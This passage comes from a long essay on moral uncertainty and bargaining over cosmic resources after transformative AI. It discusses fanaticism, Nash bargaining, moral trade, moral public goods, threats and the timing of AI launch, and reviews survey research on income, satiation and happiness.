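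The method would permit a smaller gift. On the same figures, giving everyone alive a million watts would prevent between about 20,000 and 2 million future lives, far fewer than the 8.3 billion people who would benefit. But 10^35 future lives is a modest estimate, because it assumes that each person uses a great deal of starlight. If the alternative is digital minds that run on 20 watts, each person's million watts could support 50,000 of them instead, and the method might not permit even this smaller gift.

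I think many people would respond that something has gone wrong with the method.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. She still devotes nearly all her time and money to helping them, because about 10^19 of them are alive at any time. Philosophers call this reasoning fanatical, since a view she considers very unlikely determines nearly everything she does.

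Fanaticism may not even favour total utilitarianism. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who has almost no faith in a religion on which saving one soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. If the largest stakes always win, she should fund missionaries instead of malaria nets, and cosmic resources might have to go to missionaries too. A defender of the unscaled method can reply that 10^25 lives matter enormously if they matter at all, and that someone with substantial credence in total utilitarianism isn't fanatical to count them. That reply seems right if her credence is 50%, but not if it is one in a million.

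### Ways to defend the gift

Scaling the views defeats the objection by treating total utilitarianism as having no more at stake overall than the other views. A total utilitarian would say this misdescribes the view, because the claim that so many lives matter is central to it. Scaling can also lead to poor choices in small decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider someone with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism, who only slightly prefers the taste of meat. It seems she should skip the meat. But if she scales the views over just these two options, the gap between the better and worse option is 1 on each view, so eating meat scores 0.6 and skipping it scores 0.4.

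Range scaling is also sensitive to options that nobody would choose. In another of their examples, a grant-maker is torn between counting all animals and counting only humans:

| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 |
| Painful research on rats | −50 | 0 |

With equal credences and range scaling, disease eradication ranks first if the rat research is not on the list. Adding the rat research widens the range on the all-animals view from 10 to 70. This shrinks the scaled differences between the other proposals on that view, so cash transfers rank first instead. Measuring the range only over options that no other option beats on every view fixes this case.

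Bargaining avoids the objection in a different way. Multiplying all of a view's values by ten, or by 10^25, multiplies every Nash product by the same factor, so the best division stays the same. But bargaining doesn't rule out fanaticism completely. A view with 1% credence can still determine the outcome if failing to agree would be disastrous according to the other view and almost harmless according to the 1% view.

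Nash bargaining also treats some gambles as equivalent to compromises. If value is proportional to spending, someone splitting a budget between poverty and animal welfare should, on this method, be just as happy to toss a suitably weighted coin and give everything to the winning cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept that. In 2019 they tentatively preferred expected value with scaling to Nash bargaining, but in the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they left open which method is better.

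A moral parliament's choices can go in a circle. With three equally likely views, two thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Newberry and Ord consider this a major defect, but one that is hard to avoid. They cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every way of handling uncertainty is reckless about tiny chances of huge payoffs, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices.

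She could instead adopt a bounded impartialist view, which gives everyone's good equal weight but, unlike total utilitarianism, limits how valuable a future can be. Suppose the limit is the value of a trillion ordinary lives, and extra lives add less and less value as the future approaches it. Losing one part in 10^8 of the resources then reduces the future's value by at most that of 10,000 lives. Even if a star were worth only one extra ordinary life to each recipient, she would still favor the gift at equal credences if the limit were below about 8 × 10^17 lives.

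A drawback of a bounded view is that vast numbers of happy lives can add almost nothing once the future is good enough. Someone who holds this view would refuse even a slight extra risk to a good future in exchange for a future many trillions of times larger. She also has to be nearly certain of the bound, because if she gives even a one-in-a-million credence to the unbounded version and doesn't scale it, giving everyone a star still means at least 10^19 fewer lives in expectation.

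Finally, she could accept limits on what anyone may do to living people, however much good would result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that even someone almost certain that only consequences matter might reasonably refuse to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because of her doubt. Such limits would stop her from killing existing people or seizing their homes to make room for digital minds. But they don't obviously require her to give anyone a star, unless living people already own the stars. And if she treats a limit as one more view in an unscaled sum, 10^25 lives will outweigh it. Giving violations infinite weight would prevent that, but then the slightest credence in any absolute prohibition would determine all her choices.

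All of these defences have drawbacks, but scaling and bargaining work even for someone with high credence in unbounded total utilitarianism. Their drawbacks are mostly odd results in other decisions. Someone who finds those results harder to accept than the loss of 10^25 possible lives has a consistent reason to refuse the gift.

### Sharing with digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom also think the answer depends on how one handles moral uncertainty. One approach might direct all resources to creating super-beneficiaries, even if that is unlikely to be the best use of them. They find it more plausible that one should set aside some resources for existing humans, even if it would probably be better not to. This reasoning underlies their 99.99% policy, which they also recommend as a way to respect moral disagreement and avoid conflict. They would add strong measures against creating digital minds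 with extremely bad lives, because humans can thrive without such minds and nearly every moral view condemns creating them.

Before anyone creates super-beneficiaries, a person-affecting view gives humans priority over them. Once they exist, they count morally as existing people too, and the view no longer favours humans. If she decides then, her uncertainty between the two views would give humans much less protection.

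Ordinary egalitarian principles would create the same pressure. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income. If digital minds can copy themselves quickly and have an equal claim to the income, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. A payment that gave everyone equal benefits would go mostly to digital minds, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. In a democracy, digital minds could also outvote humans and change property rules.

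Shulman and Bostrom think the compromise would be harder to keep stable than to describe. One option is to create digital minds that mostly want to uphold it and will design their successors to do the same. Shulman and Bostrom think it may be permissible to protect human privileges this way, and compare it to protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly or white rhinos. But they worry about designing minds to agree to their own smaller share, since many people would object to engineering children's preferences like that.

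One test of whether limits on digital minds are discriminatory is to ask whether similar limits would be acceptable among humans. If people could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would probably limit reproduction or make parents post a bond to cover the child's needs. Similar limits on digital minds would then not discriminate against them for being digital. This justifies controlling how fast they multiply, but it doesn't show that those who already exist should get less per head than humans.

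### How fast to develop AI

The conflict over when to build superintelligence remains, because everybody has to live with the same launch date and the same risk. Bostrom's paper on timing compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary mortality. His models account for progress in safety, better quality of life, a preference for earlier benefits, and diminishing returns to extra years. Even with these factors, accepting a high probability of catastrophe is often worthwhile for existing people, and giving extra weight to the worst off favours moving even sooner. For many parameter settings, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

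In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth and that it may be one caucus in a moral parliament. He had planned to analyse timing from an impersonal perspective too but left that for future work, so he doesn't say what the full parliament would decide.

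Satiable wants reduce the conflict between moral views. Bostrom's limit of about 97% on the risk of an immediate launch assumes that existing people value all 1,400 years. If they wanted only 100 more years, the limit would fall to 60%, which is still far too high for an impartialist.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of those alive. On a person-affecting view, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least about 0.7 percentage points. On an impartialist view, a cut of one part in 5 billion is enough to make up for the galaxies lost by waiting. The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 30 million.

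Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20% today and halves every seven years. If a safe launch benefits only people who live to see it, the best time to launch on the person-affecting view is in about 11 years, when the risk is just under 7%. On the impartialist view, the best time is in about 186 years, when everyone now alive would be dead. If the two views have equal credence and the outcome without an agreement is extinction, the Nash solution is to launch in about 18 years, at a risk of 3.4%.

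Existing people would lose only about 1% of the value of their best plan under that compromise. On the impartialist view, it loses 3.4% of the expected value of the entire future, more than three million times the fraction needed to give everyone a star. Actors who care mainly about their own survival may not wait even that long, since according to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* they should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

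## Bargains between people with different values

Someone unsure between moral views can decide on her own how to divide resources between them. But many people will probably control resources when transformative AI arrives, and some of them will be sure of their views. A convinced total utilitarian would not give every living person a star out of moral doubt, but she may agree to do so if she gets something in return.

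### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as any trade that people can make only because their moral views differ. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Victoria thinks this roughly doubles the good she does for animals at a modest cost, and Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the inconvenience. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

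Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, applies the same idea to a contest over the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if most habitats disappear. In his example, each side has a 50% chance of controlling the first human-level AI and imposing its values. If winning is worth 100 to each side and losing 0, each expects 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and to keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that both sides would value this at about 60, so both would do better than by fighting.

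Both sides gain from a bargain because they can secure their most important wants first. Tomasik contrasts these bargainers with someone who thinks that a happy brain's value rises with the square of its size. Half of all matter would give her only a quarter of the value of all of it, so she would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything. He thinks people with values like hers are rare. A more familiar obstacle is that offering people money for something they hold sacred tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they may give it up for something else they hold sacred.

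### The Milky Way arrangement

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine that most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group is total utilitarian. The majority turns the Milky Way into a utopia by common-sense standards, and the utilitarians settle every other galaxy within reach. Bostrom suggested nearly the same division in 2014 for an AI powerful enough to impose it, but in Moorhouse and MacAskill's version both groups have a reason to agree to it.

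By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the utilitarians would give up less than one part in 100 million of the reachable galaxies, even if probes were launched at only half the speed of light. The majority would still have about 30 stars for each person now alive.

But the majority might also care about what happens outside the Milky Way. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a person who is satisfied if her own "neck of the woods" is how she wants it and the rest of the future contains nothing she finds morally repugnant. She would accept the arrangement only if the utilitarians also agreed to limits on what they do elsewhere, and they could lose far more from those limits than from giving up one galaxy.

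Several differences between people could make their wants resource-compatible:

- They may value different places, as everyday and cosmic values do in the example of near and distant resources.
- They may differ in patience. People alive now may want resources soon, while a patient utilitarian doesn't mind when happy lives take place. The Sun has about five billion years left, so its output over the next 10,000 years is only one part in 500,000 of what remains.
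- They may differ in their attitude to risk. Nobody may know whether aliens have settled a distant galaxy until a probe gets there. If a galaxy of 250 billion stars has a 50% chance of being empty, a utilitarian might value a claim to it at 125 billion stars. Someone who wants only one star would rather have a nearby one for certain.
- One use of resources may serve two values. If some people care only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

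Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect superintelligent AI to make deals easier. It could search for them with little effort, and it might make contracts that nobody can break.

### Bargains between linear views

If two people have linear wants, are equally patient and don't care about location, they can gain little from trade unless they find uses of resources that serve both their values. Suppose each controls one galaxy. Alone, each gets one galaxy's worth of what she wants. If they put both galaxies to a shared use that achieves a fraction h of the most value possible by each person's standards, each gets 2h, so they gain only if h is more than one half. Even a perfect compromise, with h equal to 1, would only double what each gets. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes this limit and adds that a hundredfold gain would require a single use that is nearly ideal for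 100 different value systems.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even two linear views will usually share a nearly ideal use of resources. Today, people who value pleasure and people who value satisfied preferences can agree on better health, since it helps with both. With much better technology, the first group might aim for an undifferentiated bliss that leaves hardly any preferences to satisfy. Similar values may not make bargaining easier. Two people who both prize worship but serve different gods can't honour both gods with one ceremony, and each might get a better deal from an environmentalist.

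People with satiable wants would trade their surplus to people with linear wants, who could be galaxy collectors as easily as utilitarians. This is a problem for premise 4, that everything left over can go to what impartialists value. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear wants as in the whole population. So if one person in 1,000 is an altruist and wealth is evenly spread, only about 1% of the surplus would go to altruistic uses. The altruists might also disagree about what is best.

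### Moral public goods

Even selfish people with linear wants could gain a lot from a different kind of deal. Forethought's 2026 essay describes a hypothetical million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good, so if they act alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree on the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of something she values a thousandth as much, which makes her a thousand times better off.

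If N people each value the shared good at a fraction m of the private one, pooling multiplies what each of them gets by m × N, so it is worthwhile whenever N is greater than 1/m.

A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit personally. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he benefits equally from the relief of poverty, no matter who pays for it. Paul Christiano gives an example in *Moral public goods*. A kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant, and cares as much about herself as about all the peasants together. Everyone's welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so extra income has diminishing returns, and a dollar raises a peasant's welfare 10,000 times as much as a noble's. But a noble cares a million times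 less about any one peasant than about herself, so she gets 100 times as much value from keeping a dollar as from giving it away. If all thousand nobles give a dollar, though, each gets ten times as much value as she gives up. It could therefore make sense for every noble to vote for a tax to help the peasants, even though none would give the money voluntarily.

Pooling is compatible with the limit on trade between linear views because the limit applies to people who have only their private aims to trade over, while pooling requires many people who also share an aim, however weakly. If only two people pooled, and each valued the shared good a thousandth as much as her own simulations, each would get 0.2% as much value as before. Either kind of deal can multiply what people get by at most the number of people involved. As that number grows, it becomes harder to find a use of resources that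 suits everyone's private aims, but pooling still works because everyone already values the shared good.

The shared good may not be what an impartialist wants. Forethought mentions that people might agree to leave large parts of space as nature reserves or to punish wrongdoers excessively. People might also prefer a good shared by a smaller group. Suppose a nationalist values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as the good that all humanity shares. She does better by pooling with one billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide, since she gets a tenth as much of something she values 100 times more. Pooling might not change anything if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on moral aims regardless of what it buys. Forethought thinks this fits how people give today, since they rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is far more effective than they thought.

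Free-riding may be a bigger obstacle. Each person would most like the others to fund the shared good while she keeps her simulations. Forethought modelled a contract that takes effect if 90% of people sign it. If 100 million people valued the shared good 0.001% as much as the private one, each signatory would gain $900 of value for every dollar she paid. Yet the contract would take effect only 0.001% of the time, because a signature matters only if it brings the total to 90%. If people valued the shared good 0.1% as much, the contract would take effect 99% of the time.

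Requiring everyone to sign a deal would remove the temptation to free-ride, but one stubborn person could then block it. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought therefore prefers a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

### When to bargain

A person may settle for a much smaller share of resources if she bargains while poor than if she bargains once rich. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider people with both satiable and linear wants. While such a person is poor, she mainly wants a good life, which a small share provides. Once she is rich, all her unmet wants are linear.

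Suppose a lavish life is worth 100 points to someone with satiable preferences and takes a negligible share of the cosmos. Owning all the rest would add 10 points, and owning part of it would add proportionally less. She bargains with a total utilitarian, and neither gets any of the cosmos if they fail to agree. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives her the lavish life and nothing more. But if she already has a lavish life before they bargain, the 100 points aren't a gain from the deal, and she gets half the cosmos. That half is worth only 5 points to her, but giving it up halves the value the utilitarian gets.

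An early settlement takes so few resources only if she values a lavish life more than owning the rest of the cosmos. If owning the rest were worth 200 points to her, she would get a quarter of it even while poor.

If she were sure to become rich and still have a say, waiting would give her 105 points instead of 100. But if waiting carries more than about a 5% chance of leaving her with nothing, she should settle early. The utilitarian has much more to lose from delay. However, the technology that could make their contract unbreakable may not exist until after everyone is rich. An early deal would have to rely on ordinary laws and promises, and people who later wanted galaxies would have a reason to reopen it.

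Other groups may want to wait because they expect to become more powerful. Tomasik compares them to company founders who turn down an early offer because they hope to sell for more later. He thinks the small movement to reduce wild animal suffering could grow a lot, so he wouldn't want it to settle for too little now.

But he also thinks the easiest time to divide the cosmos is before the first probes leave. If a congress met at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light years across, messages to or from its furthest members would take 55 million years. Checking whether distant settlers had kept their promises would be harder still, since they could destroy any inspectors. Tomasik suggests either allocating territory in advance or sending the same agreed mix of projects everywhere, so that no one would gain by settling more than their share. Both plans require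 settlers to keep the same goals for billions of years, which he expects to be very difficult.

### Threats

People can also gain bargaining power by being willing to make things worse. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. She could offer to treat her own animals better for a price, which would be a moral trade. She could instead threaten to mistreat many animals she would otherwise have left alone, unless Bob gives her resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

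Whether Alice is offering a trade or making a threat depends on what she would have done otherwise, which is hard to verify. Ord describes a similar problem with moral trade, where someone who thinks animals have no moral value might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop offering to pay if they thought their offers made things worse. Bob has less control over threats. He can refuse to pay, and a reputation for refusing might deter Alice, but she may carry out the threat anyway.

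The damage this does depends on how a moral view weighs bad things against good ones. Suppose 1% of resources go to carrying out threats and 99% to good uses. The table shows the result for several kinds of view that Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish, assuming that 1% is enough to reach any limit on value.

| How the view counts good and bad | Value of the future, relative to the best possible |
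| --- | --- |
| No limits, and bad uses count as much as good ones | 98% |
| No limits, and bad uses count 100 times as much | −1% |
| Upper limit on good minus bad, with equal weights | 100% |
| Equal limits on good and bad, counted separately | 0% |
| Limit on good but not on bad, counted separately | Possibly far below zero |

Someone with a bounded impartialist view would lose little by giving everyone a star. But if she counts good and bad separately, good uses of the remaining resources can't make up for even a few threats carried out against her values. Total utilitarians who count good and bad equally are much less vulnerable to such threats.

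People can lose from threats even if nobody ever carries one out. People who morally object to making threats may give up most of their resources to people who don't.

Better enforcement could make threats a bigger problem, because technology that lets people make unbreakable promises also lets them make credible threats, for instance by altering their own minds so that they will follow through. A law that upheld trades and punished threats would help, but people who expect to gain from threats would have a reason to reject it, and Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure it would be stable. They still think preventing threats is important enough to justify large sacrifices. There is little published research on threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

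MacAskill thinks partial moral agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a near-best future. In Forethought's summary of the paper, he guesses that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5 to 10% of the best achievable. The possibility of compromise raised his estimate from below 1%, but he is still not very optimistic.

### People with nothing to offer

Tomasik argues that the terms of a compromise depend on power, with each side's influence roughly proportional to its chance of winning a fight. That could be bad for most existing people, because transformative AI would replace almost all human labour, leaving them to bargain with whatever property, votes and legal rights the powerful still respected.

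However, people who want little need little bargaining power. A utilitarian group should give everyone alive a star to avoid a conflict that it has more than a one in 10^8 chance of losing, even before counting the damage from fighting. The same reasoning favours Shulman and Bostrom's policy C over a contest. Existing people could therefore be very weak and still get a star each. If they had no power at all, they would get nothing from bargaining and would have to rely on epsilon-magnanimity, the slight generosity of whoever was in control.

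Concentrated power also reduces the range of values represented in a bargain. If ten rulers were chosen at random from all of humanity, the chance that any of them held a particular moral view shared by one person in 1,000 would be only about 1%.

It would also remove the gains from pooling. Forethought illustrates this with a model world of 10 billion people and $100 trillion. People in it want basics such as food and shelter for themselves, with diminishing returns. They also value a shared good and simulations of themselves, both linearly, but they value the simulations five billion times as much.

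| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people pooling | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The single ruler spends $400 on his own basics and nothing on anyone else's, because people in this model don't value each other's basics.

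Forethought also gives a reason a ruler might fund the shared good anyway. If the universe contains many decision-makers similar to him, his choice is evidence about theirs, so he might choose the shared good expecting them to do the same. This argument, known as evidential cooperation in large worlds, would persuade only a ruler who accepts a disputed theory of rational choice and believes that enough distant minds resemble his own.

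Concentrated power can leave slightly more for the shared good. Suppose one star fully satisfies each person's private wants, and everyone spends whatever is left on the shared good. A selfish ruler would keep one star, while separate owners would keep one each, reducing the resources left for the shared good by at most about one part in 10^8. An impartialist who isn't sure which model is right therefore has a strong reason to prefer shared power, provided people can pool their resources and prevent threats.

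## Surveys and well-being data on whether wants are limited

Impartialists give up little under the compromises described so far only if existing people's wants are satisfied, or nearly satisfied, at a modest level of wealth. People whose lives improve equally with every doubling of their wealth, and people who want to collect galaxies, would want more than a star. Surveys give some idea of how common such people are, but the results are easy to misread without a little mathematics.

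### Bounded and unbounded utility

Utility measures how well someone's life goes, or how fully it meets her wants. Suppose hers is −1/c, where c is her consumption. At c = 1, her utility is −1. As her consumption rises, her utility approaches 0 but never reaches it, so her gain can't exceed 1. A hundredfold rise in consumption brings her utility to −0.01, giving her 99% of the possible gain.

If every doubling helps her equally, her utility is instead log c, which has no maximum. Each tenfold rise also adds a fixed amount. On an ordinary graph, both curves rise steeply and then become less steep, so a logarithmic curve can look as if it is approaching a maximum when it isn't.

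Economists often use one formula that covers both cases:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η)

When η equals 1, utility is log c instead. The higher η is, the faster extra consumption loses value. Doubling someone's consumption divides the value of their next dollar by 2^η. Utility has an upper bound only if η is greater than 1. In that case, multiplying consumption by k gives a fraction 1 − k^(1−η) of the gain possible from raising consumption without limit.

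The last two columns of the table apply this to a million watts or one Sun for everyone alive, assuming that consumption grows in proportion to energy use, which averages 1,400 watts today.

| η | Gain from a hundredfold rise | Rise needed for 99% of the gain | A million watts each | One Sun each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99% | 100-fold | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 10,000-fold | 96% | Over 99.99% |
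| 1.1 | 37% | 10^20-fold | 48% | 99.5% |
| 1 or less | No maximum | No rise is enough | No maximum | No maximum |

Even if η were only 1.1, a star each would nearly satisfy people, although a million watts each would get them only about halfway to full satisfaction. If η were 0.5, utility would grow with the square root of consumption, and 0.01% of the accessible resources would give humans only 1% of the utility they could get from all of them. Shulman and Bostrom's policy C would then be a terrible deal for humans.

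### How much money people say they want

*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (Bain, 2022) describes a survey that Bain ran with fellow psychologist Renata Bongiorno. They asked about 8,000 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and say how much money they wanted in it. People might have chosen less because they associated great wealth with long hours or crime, so Bain and Bongiorno presented the money as prizes in hypothetical lotteries with equal chances of winning. The eight prizes ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the last. The largest would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

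Bain reasoned that if everyone had unlimited wants, everyone would choose the top prize. In every country only a minority did, from 8% in China to 39% in Indonesia. In most countries, the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the majority chose $1 million or less. *So you want to be very rich*, a research news item from the European Union's CORDIS, reports that most Americans, by contrast, needed at least €95 million.

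Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that the most popular prizes were between $1 million and $10 million, very few people chose $1 billion, and a significant number chose the top prize of $100 billion. This suggests there may be two kinds of people, a majority with a fairly definite idea of enough and a minority who want as much as they can get. Younger people and city dwellers were more likely to choose the top prize, but gender, class and education made little difference. People who chose it were more likely to say they would spend the money on social problems, although most of them planned to spend it on themselves.

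These sums are tiny next to the AI labour that a million watts would give each person, which Shulman estimates would be worth $44 billion a year. At that rate, each person would receive $10 million worth every two hours and $100 billion worth in a little over two years. The comparison is rough because it uses today's wages, but if people meant what they told Bain and Bongiorno, most would be content with much less than a star. Some who chose the top prize may have wanted to be the richest person in the world, which is a positional good.

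But it is hard to know what people meant. Every lottery had the same odds, so $100 billion was at least as good as $10 million for anyone who could give the surplus away. Someone who chose $10 million may have been modest, afraid of the attention that comes with a huge fortune, or unable to picture the difference between the larger sums, and nobody had to turn down real money. The survey could also overstate how many people have unlimited wants, because someone who chose the largest prize might not have wanted more. And all the prizes were for spending in today's world, where no amount of money buys an extra thousand years of life.

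Some economists replied that there was already evidence that wants are insatiable. They pointed to Richard Easterlin's analysis of a long-running US survey, which asked people which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The goods included a holiday home, nice clothes and a second car. Easterlin concluded that as people's incomes rose, their wants rose equally fast, so they always wanted about two more goods than they had.

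*Are people's economic wants insatiable* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) reanalysed the full sample of 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants. But a list of ten goods is a poor test, because anyone who owned all ten would count as fully satisfied even if they also wanted a yacht. In *Is modern economics built on a lie*, Bain accepts that the list is too short but complains that reviewers used this against his analysis and not against Easterlin's. The complaint seems fair, but since the flaw affects both analyses, neither side has much evidence.

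The same survey asked whether people wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, and only about half wanted either. These questions have no built-in ceiling, so they are better evidence that many people's wants are modest. However, the share who wanted wealth grew between the 1970s and the 1990s, so a person's answer today may be a poor guide to what she will want after a few decades of rapid growth.

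### Income and happiness

Researchers have far more data on how people feel than on how much they want. They distinguish between emotional well-being (how people feel from day to day) and life evaluation (how people rate their lives when they think about them).

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported on more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of US residents. Life evaluation kept rising with the logarithm of income, but emotional well-being stopped rising at about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) write in *Income and emotional well-being* that this figure was only the midpoint of an income band from $60,000 to $90,000.

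*Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (Jebb et al., 2018) found plateaus for both kinds of well-being in Gallup data on more than 1.7 million people worldwide. It put the plateau for life evaluation at $95,000. Gallup's summary gives $60,000 for positive emotions such as enjoyment and $75,000 for negative ones such as worry, though the figures vary by region.

Matthew Killingsworth measured emotional well-being differently and found no plateau. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), he used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed US adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments, and collected more than 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with a slope of 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. Life satisfaction also rose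 without a plateau.

Killingsworth thought the earlier result might have come from yes-or-no questions. Someone who answers yes when asked if she was happy yesterday can't show that she would have been happier with more money. In the studies that found a plateau in emotional well-being, over 70% of answers from even the poorest group were at the top of the scale for positive feelings. In his study, only 5.5% of answers were at the top. His sample was not representative of the US population, though its incomes closely matched the census.

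Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to resolve the conflict, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They found both patterns in Killingsworth's data. Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then nearly stopped rising. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope fell from 1.90 below that income to 0.34 above it. The slope stayed roughly constant for people in the middle and became steeper for the happiest 30%.

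Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, doubts that even this smaller plateau is real. Killingsworth and colleagues had taken the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study and fitted separate lines on either side of it, which allowed for a jump in happiness at the threshold. When Arslan estimated the curve's shape from the data instead, a line with a bend did not fit clearly better than a straight one. If happiness flattened at all, it did so above $200,000, where there were few people to measure.

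All these effects are small. Median happiness in households earning $15,000 and $250,000 differed by about five points on a 100-point scale. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. Some studies of US time-use diaries, reviewed in *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

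Happiness may also raise people's incomes. Lotteries avoid this problem because luck decides who wins. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw. Large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives than similar players, and the difference lasted for over a decade with no sign of fading. So at least part of the relationship exists because money makes people more satisfied, although these prizes were far smaller than a generous share of cosmic resources.

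### Growth for everyone at once

In the cosmic case, everyone would get rich together. If people mainly care about having more than others, comparing a rich person with a poorer neighbour exaggerates how much people would gain from that growth.

In *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026) compared well-being with both individual income and national economic growth, using answers from over 1.5 million people in 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. People rated their lives from 0 to 10, where 10 was the best possible life for them. Other things equal, people with twice the income rated their lives about 0.3 points higher. Average well-being rose significantly faster where the economy grew faster in low-income countries, but not in high-income ones.

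The result for rich countries is weaker evidence of a limit than it seems. If a country's income grows by 15% over the decade, the estimate for individuals predicts a gain of less than 0.06 points, which would be hard to detect. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, found that people's emotional well-being rose as their own country's economy grew. It measured feelings with several graded questions, which may explain why studies with cruder measures missed the relationship.

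### Estimates of η from the surveys

These studies also give rough estimates of η, if people's answers are proportional to their utility. Under the general formula, the slope of utility against the logarithm of consumption is c^(1−η). This slope is constant if η = 1, and if η = 2 it falls to a third when consumption triples.

Killingsworth's two nearly equal slopes therefore point to an η close to 1. For the unhappiest people in the joint reanalysis, η would be about 2.6 if typical incomes above the $100,000 line were three times those below it. For the happiest people, whose slope grew steeper, η would be below 1. Oparina and colleagues' worldwide data also suggest a value slightly below 1 at higher incomes, because most people in the richest quarter rated their lives higher than a logarithmic curve predicts. (That curve doesn't adjust for the countries they live in, and rich people tend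 to live in countries with better health and stronger social support.)

The average person's utility seems to lie almost exactly on the boundary between bounded and unbounded, so a small error in η makes an enormous difference when the resources are cosmic. If η were 1.1, one Sun each would deliver 99.5% of the possible gain, but the slope at three times the income would be only about 10% lower than if η were 1. Killingsworth's survey could not reliably detect that difference, because the standard error of the slope is about 6% for the whole sample, given a correlation of 0.09 among 33,391 people, and larger for either half.

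### Happiness among the very rich

Few surveys include people with very high incomes. *Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compares the life satisfaction of 33,269 US adults with that of two wealthy groups from earlier studies, 2,129 millionaires and 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, people with low incomes averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale, and the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. The wealthy were also clearly more satisfied than people earning over $500,000 a year. Killingsworth concludes that the relationship between money and happiness continues far up the range of income and wealth.

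The original studies of the two wealthy groups make this less convincing. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) found that average satisfaction among 2,129 millionaires varied only from 5.79 to 5.97 across wealth bands from $1.5 million to over $15 million. More than a third of them had personal incomes below $50,000. The millionaires were much more satisfied than Killingsworth's top earners but often had far lower incomes, so income can't explain the difference. They also came from 17 countries and answered a differently worded question.

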